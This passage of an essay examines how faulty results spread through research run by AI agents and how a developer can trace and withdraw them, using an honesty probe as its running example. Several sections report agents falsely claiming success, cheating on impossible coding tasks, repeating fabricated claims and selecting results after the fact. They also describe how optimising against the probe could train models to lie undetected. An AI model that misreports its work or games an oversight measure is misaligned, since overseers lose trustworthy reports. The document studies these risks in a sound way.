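The six-week deadline in the probe's acceptance record might suit human teams but be far too long for agents that finish a project every day. The developer could also cap the number of projects that rely on the probe, which would limit the damage from an error however quickly those projects are finished.

### Landmark studies in cancer research

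Some medical research has built on unconfirmed results. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes how scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen spent a decade trying to confirm published findings before pursuing them further. They tested 53 studies that they considered landmarks and confirmed 6. When an attempt failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory.

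Some of the unconfirmed papers started whole fields. Hundreds of later papers expanded on the original observation without checking whether it was true. Some of the findings also led to clinical trials, so many patients probably received treatments that would not work.

Cancer trials mainly measure survival, so it takes years to learn whether a laboratory finding helps patients. Faster laboratory work would have produced more papers in those years, but researchers would not have learned the answer much sooner.

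Amgen's figure is hard to interpret because its scientists deliberately chose papers that reported something completely new, and the company published little about which studies failed or how it tested them. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) is better documented. It repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. Of the 112 effects that could be judged by several criteria, 46 percent replicated. The median positive effect was 85 percent smaller than the original. The researchers had planned 193 experiments but could not complete the other 143, often because they lacked details, data or materials from the original work.

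According to the same paper, earlier studies of the nerve disease ALS had reported that more than 100 potential drugs slowed the disease in a type of mouse, but a research institute that retested them found no benefit. Eight of these drugs also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions and involved thousands of people.

### The scaling laws of 2020

AI research had a milder case between 2020 and 2022. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size, the amount of text it is trained on, and the computing power used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little text. It recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. This advice influenced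 the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computing power. They predicted that Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing power as Gopher. It outperformed Gopher and other larger models on a wide range of tasks. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

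| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Using the 2020 law did little to expose the mistake, because a larger model trained with more computing power usually improves on its predecessors even when model size and the amount of training text are poorly balanced. Developers could typically afford to train each large model only once, so they had no smaller model trained with the same computing power for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla rule improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten over much of the range of scales that developers use, and that the gain grows with scale.

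Two years later, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) established what had gone wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, they reproduced the 2020 law and then removed its problems one at a time. They wrote the best model size as proportional to *C*ᵃ, where *C* is the computing power. Hoffmann's team had found an *a* of about 0.5, while their reproduction of the 2020 law gave 0.84. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, lowered *a* to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training, which had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Choosing the optimizer's settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50.

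Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the discrepancy to how the learning rate falls during training, but Porian and colleagues found that adjusting this had little effect. As with Adam, the advice worked even though the explanation was wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the bias in the Kaplan law to studying small models and leaving out their embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Some researchers continued to leave out these parameters after the law was superseded. Pearce and Song list several studies that do so, some as recent as 2024.

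### Error rates in published AI papers

The 5 percent in the chain calculation was only an illustration. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides an estimate from real papers. It used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. At NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

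Most of the mistakes were minor. But 24 percent of papers at ICLR, 31 percent at NeurIPS and 36 percent in the journal TMLR had at least one that was potentially substantive, meaning it could change some results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Across all 2,500 papers, the share was about 27 percent. An error rate of 5 percent would therefore be roughly right if one in five of the papers with a potentially substantive mistake had one that undermined a result later work needs.

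People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83 percent of them. The checker found only 60 percent of the mistakes that the researchers planted in other papers. It reads the paper without rerunning the experiments, so it would miss a score that came from faulty code. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that another audit, by Fazekas and Kovács, found inconsistent performance figures in about 30 percent of 100 highly cited papers.

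An agent's own report can be much less reliable than a published paper. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the claims had passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only after the researchers built mandatory checks into the system.

### Why later work by AI may miss the error

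People who build on a faulty result sometimes notice that something is wrong. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that errors in alignment research by AI agents will probably be harder to notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

An error can go undetected because agents often run on the same language model. They share its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data, so an agent that checks a result may have the same blind spot as the agent that produced it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave, and the theory is wrong, the error undermines all ten. A developer who counted them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

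Training on human approval may also hide errors, because it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 percent of the time. People can still easily catch many such cases, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder as agents take on work that is difficult to check.

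Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might never check the file names.

Errors spread furthest when they are in a metric. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure affects all the work aimed at improving its score. The probe could easily become such a measure. Suppose the second project ranks training methods by how few lies the probe flags, and hundreds of agents then look for methods with an even lower count. Some methods will make models more honest, and others will make models lie in ways the probe misses. Both kinds lower the count, so the agents could keep improving it while the models became less honest.

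Small examples of agents passing errors along already exist. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studied systems in which several agents write a research report together. In one case, a search agent made up a claim, and two other agents repeated it unchanged through to the final report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of models and software. In all eight, it found that agents often failed to check their writing against their findings, or to revise it when the two did not match.

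An error can also enter the next model's training data. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that the flawed result would then shape that model's hypotheses and experiments, and that repeating the work with the same kind of AI would produce "not an independent test but an echo". The scientific literature already contains too many positive results, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) discusses the concern that AI scientists trained on this literature will amplify that bias.

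Human scientists also share training, methods and fashions, as the cancer studies show. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but expect agents to have more in common. They do not estimate how much more, though other researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

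This makes the common practice of asking several models to vote less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but correct models were often outvoted.

A simple formula estimates how many independent votes a group of models is worth:

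effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators, across three sets of questions, were 4.0 to 5.8. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. The difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

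Those models are now fairly old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table compares groups of judges on the same 400 questions. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were much smaller and less accurate.

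| Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All six and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A developer that asks a second model to forecast the probe's performance may therefore learn little more than it would from the first alone.

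All these studies used questions with known answers. Research projects are longer and more varied, so agents might have more chances to notice a mistake or to repeat one.

### Ten successes from one evaluation

Suppose ten projects have used the probe and succeeded. Each is the weak kind of success described earlier, which multiplies the odds that the probe works by 1.5. The developer started with 80 percent confidence, or odds of 4 to 1. If the successes are independent, the odds become

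4 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 231 to 1

which is over 99 percent confidence. But perhaps all ten projects measured honesty with the same faulty set of questions, because it was convenient and every agent considered it standard. Once the first project had succeeded on those questions, the others would have succeeded whether or not the probe worked. Only the first success counts, so the odds are 6 to 1 and the confidence is about 86 percent.

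| How the ten successes are related | Worth this many independent successes | Confidence in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 99.6% |
| Correlated at 0.39, as in Kohli's panel | 2.2 | about 91% |
| All rely on one faulty evaluation | 1 | 86% |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective votes describes averages, not odds. The other two rows show that a developer who treats the successes as independent will put the chance of a faulty probe at about one in 230, when it is really one in seven.

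### What limits the spread

A later project may correct an error in an earlier result, or may not need the part that was wrong. Suppose one of these happens half the time. In the chain of 20 results, the effective error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance that the conclusion is sound rises from 36 to 60 percent. In the branching calculation, each affected result passes the error to one later result on average instead of two, so after five cycles the error has reached about 5 later results instead of 62. If projects stop the error more than half the time, it tends to die out.

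An early error sometimes has little effect on later results. In Sherlock's fault-injection experiments, later steps often corrected errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper differed from those given by a standard formula by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. Repeating the analysis with the formula's sizes hardly changed the recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter.

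They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Random errors mostly added uncertainty. Multiplying every size by the same factor shifted the recommended ratio but kept it constant across computing budgets. Adding a fixed amount to every size, or distorting small and large models' sizes differently, could make the ratio rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out embedding parameters, as the 2020 study did, has a similar effect to subtracting a fixed amount.

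Using different models also helps. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models' writing by how well a compression program could exploit shared patterns. The least similar pairs had 48 percent less shared failure on other tasks than the most similar pairs, though still more than chance would produce. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding weaker open-weight models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes. The vote of the three best models was still slightly more accurate, so the added variety did not fully make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

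Reviewing papers is a more practical test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again caught no additional errors. The study did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the best systems caught 82 to 84 percent of general errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers.

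In Litvak's study, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An acceptance record could help reviewers catch these, because a blank entry is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

Agents are less dependable when they have to repeat the experiments. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce results from NeurIPS 2025 papers. Even with the original code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced only 41 percent of them. Failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of the computing budget, so agents often gave up early. An agent's failure to reproduce the probe's score would therefore be weak evidence against the probe.

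Different models can still share a faulty evaluation, so the developer should also vary the methods. One project could measure honesty by comparing answers with documents the model has read, and another could use the model that lies about one subject. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find where several judges make the same mistake. For the probe, these could be a few hundred answers that people have established as lies or as honest without using the probe or the shared questions.

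## Finding the faulty result and withdrawing what rests on it

When a project that relies on the probe fails, the developer learns that something was wrong, but not whether it was the probe. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906. A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on instruments and on the theories that explain how those instruments work. If the experiment contradicts the prediction, at least one of these is wrong, but the experiment alone does not show which.

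Astronomers faced the problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and attributed the difference to an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also looked for an unseen planet to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit, and named it Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory.

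Suppose a fifth team uses the probe to find the subjects that the company's model lies about most. The team writes honest training examples on those subjects and trains the model on them, but the model is no more honest than before. The probe, the new data, the code or the idea itself could be at fault:

| Possible fault | Chance before the project | Chance after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The probe picked out the wrong subjects | 20% | 30% |
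| The new examples are poor | 10% | 15% |
| The training code has a bug | 10% | 15% |
| Extra examples on a subject don't reduce lying about it | 50% | 74% |

The first column contains guesses. If the faults are independent and any one would make the project fail, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 68 percent. Dividing each guess by that figure gives the last column, which adds to more than 100 percent because several things can be wrong at once. The failure is only weak evidence against the probe, because the idea was so speculative that it was probably the cause.

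The team could rerun the project without the probe, choosing the subjects from answers that people have already confirmed are lies. If the project succeeds, the other three parts work and the probe was at fault. If it fails again, one of the other parts is faulty. That would also explain the first failure, so the chance that the probe is faulty returns to 20 percent.

Duhem thought physicists could rarely isolate a fault by examining parts separately. He compared them to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, and not to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel of a stopped watch. A company that saves its code, data and models is closer to the watchmaker, because it can rerun old work with one part changed.

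### Search by halving

Imagine that the fifth team's training software worked a month ago but doesn't now, and agents have made 1,000 changes to it since. The team can start by testing the version after change 500. If that version fails, the first bad change is among the first 500. Otherwise, it is among the last 500. Each further test halves the remaining candidates, so finding the first bad change among *n* takes about log₂ *n* tests, or about 10 for 1,000 changes. Programmers often do this with the command `git bisect`.

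If each of the ten tests is a training run that takes a week, the search takes ten weeks. Running three tests in parallel, spaced evenly through the remaining changes, cuts the candidates to a quarter in each round. The search then needs 15 tests but takes only five weeks.

Repeatedly halving the version history finds the first bad change only if the earliest version passes, the latest fails, and every version after that change fails too. If the probe has detected hesitant wording since its first version, searching the probe's history will find nothing, because no version worked. If a project worked before it started using the probe, searching that project's history could still find the change that introduced the probe.

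Tests in AI research are often unreliable because scores vary between training runs. If each test gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises the figure to 93 percent but requires 30 tests. Repetition helps with random errors, but a flawed set of honesty questions would give the same wrong answer all three times.

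If there are several faults, halving finds one at a time. The team has to fix each one before searching for the next, so three faults take about 30 tests.

Some faults appear only when changes are combined. For example, change 300 might lower the probe's threshold and do no harm until change 800 brings in a new kind of conversation. Halving would lead to change 800, and undoing that change would make the software work again, but the low threshold would remain and could cause trouble in the next project. If the team doesn't know the order of the changes, it can't rely on simple halving, because each half may work without the other. *Delta debugging*, a method that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, handles such cases by also removing smaller groups of changes and checking whether the failure persists. It can need many more tests than halving. For comparison, testing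 every pair among 1,000 changes would take 499,500 tests.

### Logs and code

If the search leads to the probe, someone still has to find out what is wrong with it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help with this. They looked for four kinds of flaw in two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes, so that neither system could know it from its training data.

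| Flaw | What it means | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | Testing a method on datasets that make it look good | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist v2 favored easy ones when it could see the best earlier scores. |
| Data leakage | Letting test data into training | Neither did this, but both sometimes used part of the data or made up their own without saying so in the paper. |
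| Misuse of metrics | Reporting only the measure that looks best | Neither did this deliberately, but the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. |
| Selection after the fact | Trying many versions and reporting the one with the best test score | Both did this. |

To test for the last flaw, Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of an experiment and asked which was best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst results in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the reversal, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

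Luo and colleagues then used a language model to detect the flaws. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of which had that flaw. It was right 51.4 percent of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74.0 percent when also given the logs and code. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5 to 80 percent, since the code shows which data the system trained on.

Data leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted them by hand. Planted flaws may be easier to spot, but the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and a current one would probably do better. Even with the logs and code, Gemini wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given flaw, more than three-quarters of such flags would be false alarms, so people would have to check the flags. The developer should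 still save the logs of all two hundred experiments when it accepts the probe, because the write-up may contain no trace of the problem.

### Records that carry their assumptions

Once the developer knows that the probe is faulty, it has to withdraw the probe and the results that relied on it. It should keep any result that other evidence supports, to avoid redoing work unnecessarily. In 1979, Jon Doyle described software for this kind of bookkeeping, called a *truth maintenance system*, which stores each conclusion of a reasoning program together with the reasons for it. When the program gives up an assumption, the system withdraws every conclusion that no longer has a reason, then checks the conclusions that relied on those in the same way.

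Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with every set of original assumptions that would be enough to support it. In the following example, P is the assumption that the probe works, and D is the assumption that a second honesty test works. In that test, people compare a model's answers with documents the model has read.

| Result | Based on | Label | If the developer withdraws P |
|---|---|---|---|
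| 1. The filtered training data contains fewer lies | The probe | {P} | Loses its support |
| 2. Method B produces fewer lies than method A | The probe and, separately, the document test | {P} or {D} | Keeps its support |
| 3. The next model should use method B | Result 2 | {P} or {D} | Keeps its support |
| 4. Using method B on the filtered data will reduce lying more than either change alone | Results 1 and 2 together | {P} | Loses its support |
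| 5. The chatbot rarely lies | The probe | {P} | Loses its support |

All five results depend on the probe, but a rollback that discarded all of them would have thrown out results 2 and 3 for no reason.

A label is wrong if it leaves out an assumption that the result relied on. If the second team used the probe to choose which answers to compare with the documents, the document test relied on the probe too. The label {D} should then be {P, D}, and results 2 and 3 lose their support with the rest. The number of possible sets doubles with every assumption and passes a million at 20, so a large program would have to label its results with only the most important assumptions.

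De Kleer's system also records sets of assumptions that cannot all be true, which helps with Duhem's problem. Suppose two projects fail, and the only thing they share is the probe. Each project also relied on its own data and its own code, each of which had a 10 percent chance of being faulty. After the first failure, the chance that the probe is faulty rises from 20 to 57 percent. After the second, it rises to 87 percent, because the only other explanation is a separate fault in each project. Neither team could work this out alone, because someone has to know that both projects used the probe and that they didn't also share a set of honesty questions.

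### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematical papers usually state what each result relies on, so withdrawal can be simple. *Retraction Note* (2026), for a paper in theoretical computer science, is two sentences long. A referee had found a gap in the proof of a lemma that all the paper's results relied on.

A much larger withdrawal followed in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of short clauses can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Trying every combination for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH was the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work.

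Nobody could prove ETH, but many researchers assumed it to show that other problems were hard. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. If ETH is true, this takes exponential time, because a much faster method would also solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT with an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to make ETH false.

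Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that "hundreds if not thousands" of published results relied on ETH. Each named ETH as a condition, so researchers could tell immediately which ones had lost their support. Fortnow points out that those results may still be true. The reductions, which are the proofs that connect one problem to another, also remain correct. In *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness*, Ko (2026) describes a web of reductions that is intact but has lost its starting premise.

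Because the connections were still valid, researchers could repair many results by replacing the assumption. Brunner and colleagues used a weaker hypothesis from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which in effect rules out only 3-SAT algorithms whose exponent is a fixed power of *n* below 1, such as *n*⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they do not contradict SH. Brunner and colleagues proved that if a proof turns a 3-SAT formula of size *s* into another problem of size *s*ᵇ, then under SH the exponent for a problem of size *L* has to be almost *L*¹ᐟᵇ. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, *b* is 2, so the exponent is almost √*n*, very close to what ETH had given.

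Some of the repairs weaken the results more. For certain problems, ETH had implied an exponent of about *n* log *n*, but SH gives only almost *n*. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) says that many questions about the optimality of known algorithms are open again.

Two related assumptions were disproved at about the same time. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of *n* numbers that add up to zero, takes about *n*² steps. An algorithm from Anthropic takes about *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹². In *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, Fischer (2026) showed that many results in geometry that relied on this assumption hold under a different one, with almost the same proofs. Ko proved some results on data structures without any unproved assumption, but they are much weaker than the earlier ones. They show that the required time grows at least with roughly the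 square of log *n*, whereas the earlier results had implied a power of *n*.

People had built on ETH for 27 years without exposing the error. A proof that a problem is hard if ETH is true remains correct if ETH is false, so the success of this work was no evidence for ETH. The work did create opportunities to refute ETH, since a fast enough algorithm for any of those problems would have done so, but nobody found one. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why people believed such hypotheses. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Those failures were probably not independent, because researchers in one field tend to try similar techniques.

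Practical use could not have exposed the error either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Only a direct search for a faster algorithm showed that ETH was false. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared about a month later, so people might have been able to find one earlier.

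The labels worked well among specialists, but people outside the field sometimes dropped them. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) discusses the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's complaint about press reports, some of which announced that nobody could improve on the standard way to count the edits needed to turn one text into another. This had been shown only under a stronger version of ETH, which is now known to be false too. Since the refutations, researchers have become more careful. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) states the assumptions behind its results instead of relying on ETH.

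### Withdrawal in ordinary science

In most sciences, a result can be publicly contradicted and still keep its influence. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of four well-known psychology findings that large replications had contradicted. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. The classic study had 67 participants and found a very large effect. A replication of a modified version, with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, found almost none.

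Across the four cases, favorable citations of the original studies fell only slightly after the replications, and unfavorable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Researchers may have good reasons to defend a finding against a replication, but among the papers that cited both and still favored the original, only about half offered a defense.

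Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined papers that large replication projects had tested, drawn from psychology, economics and general science journals. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the difference did not change after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

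A retraction formally withdraws a result, whereas a failed replication leaves some room for argument. The VITALITY study, which Xu and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in 2025, measured how retracted trials affect the medical evidence that relies on them. The researchers started from 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included them. These reviews combine the results of many trials to estimate how well a treatment works. The researchers then repeated 3,902 of the combined analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4 percent of the analyses, and its statistical significance changed in 16 percent. Reviews with distorted conclusions had contributed evidence to 157 clinical guidelines.

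In the other 84 percent of analyses, the statistical significance stayed the same, often because the remaining trials provided enough support. Discarding every review that included a retracted trial would therefore have been a mistake, but somebody had to redo the calculations to see which conclusions still held. Systematic reviews list the trials they include, so the information needed to do this was already public. But a retraction notice appears with the retracted paper, and nobody is responsible for tracing it to the reviews and guidelines that used the paper.

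A company can give somebody that job. When the developer changes the probe's status to "withdrawn" in the acceptance record, software can immediately mark every result that depends on it and notify the teams responsible. Each team should then have a few days to redo its result, discard it or name the other evidence that supports it, and no new project should use the result until then.

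## When waiting costs less than reviewing at once

Even if the developer can withdraw a faulty milestone quickly, people still have to trace the fault and deal with the work that relied on it. Reviewing every milestone before use avoids some of that work, but people then spend hours checking milestones that were right. The comparison below counts the hours of human work each approach takes, because human attention is the scarce resource when agents do the research.

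| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a milestone is wrong | Unknown |
| *r* | Hours to review it at once | 10 |
| *q* | Share of errors that the review catches | 0.7 |
| *L* | Hours lost to an error that surfaces late | 82 |
| *j* | Hours to judge the later evidence | 0 or 3 |

The 82 hours allow one hour for each of the 62 dependents in the earlier branching example and 20 hours for tracing the fault.

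Immediate review costs *r* hours, plus the late losses from errors it misses, for an average of *r* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Deferral costs *j* + *pL*. Reviewing at once is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *r* − *j*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the extra time it takes. In the example, *q* × *L* is 57.4 hours. If judging the later evidence takes no time, the break-even error rate is 10/57.4, or about 17 percent. If it takes 3 hours, the rate is 7/57.4, or about 12 percent.

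| Chance that the milestone is wrong | Average cost of reviewing at once | Average cost of deferring (*j* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 12% | 13.0 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 20% | 14.9 hours | 19.4 hours |

Across a hundred milestones, deferral would save about 410 hours at an error rate of 5 percent but waste about 450 hours at 20 percent.

If people in other projects sit idle during the review, the developer should add their lost hours to *r*. If three projects each lost two hours, *r* would rise to 16 and the break-even rate to 23 percent. Fareed assigns a value to waiting time directly in a similar rule for agent workflows. Under that rule, a step starts early if the chance of success times the value of the time saved exceeds the chance of failure times the cost of the wasted computation by a margin the operator sets.

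### Deming's rule for factories

The quality expert W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers nearly the same rule in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory should inspect either every incoming part or none. It should inspect them all if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes Deming's example of a television maker that tested every circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a finished set cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1 percent. Only 0.015 percent of the circuits were defective, so the company was wasting almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 on each set of 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was therefore 0.05 percent,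 and an error rate of 0.1 percent justified checking every transaction.

Deming's rule is the inequality above with *q* = 1 and *j* = 0. It fits a factory that tests every finished product, where a defective part always makes the product fail and a good part never does. Research rarely works like that, because a project that used a bad probe can still look successful.

The cost of a late error is also hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that most of the cost of a defective part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

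Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, examined several cases and found that Deming's rule saved money, but some of the factories never reached that point and had to keep inspecting everything. The rule also requires a stable process, which is hard to achieve with AI agents when developers replace the underlying model every few months.

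### Estimates of *p* and *q*

Published error rates for AI research vary widely. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which four of seven AI-written papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. It also cites a benchmark in which agents failed or produced flawed work in 34.2 percent of 231 runs, though its designers built the tasks around dilemmas of research integrity. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in their partial check. These results fall on both sides of the break-even rates, so a developer needs an estimate for its own agents.

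A *q* of 0.7 roughly matches the best AI reviewer in Litvak's study of planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives overall rates of 71 percent for the best system on astrophysics papers and 81 percent on machine-learning papers. Other reviewers do much worse. The weakest system in Litvak's study caught 30 of 100 errors, and two open-weight reviewers tuned for machine-learning papers caught fewer than 3 percent.

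With *j* at 3 hours, a review that catches only 30 percent of errors raises the break-even rate from 12 to 28 percent. A poor review takes the same time as a good one and prevents less damage, which is a reason to defer but a better reason to improve the review. Giving reviewers the logs and code, for example, helped in the audits by Luo and colleagues.

AI reviewers do not reduce *r* to zero, even though they cost very little. Litvak's best system cost $0.30 per paper, but it produced 512 comments on ten papers. Nobody knows how many of those comments were right, because the original papers had flaws of their own. At five minutes per comment, a person would need more than four hours to check each paper's comments.

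### When the loss grows with the delay

The figure of 82 hours assumes that the error surfaces after five research cycles. If dependents keep branching at the same rate, a longer delay soon makes deferral a bad choice even for reliable agents:

| Cycles before discovery | Dependents | *L* in hours | Break-even error rate (*j* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 34 | 29% |
| 5 | 62 | 82 | 12% |
| 7 | 254 | 274 | 4% |
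| 10 | 2,046 | 2,066 | 0.5% |

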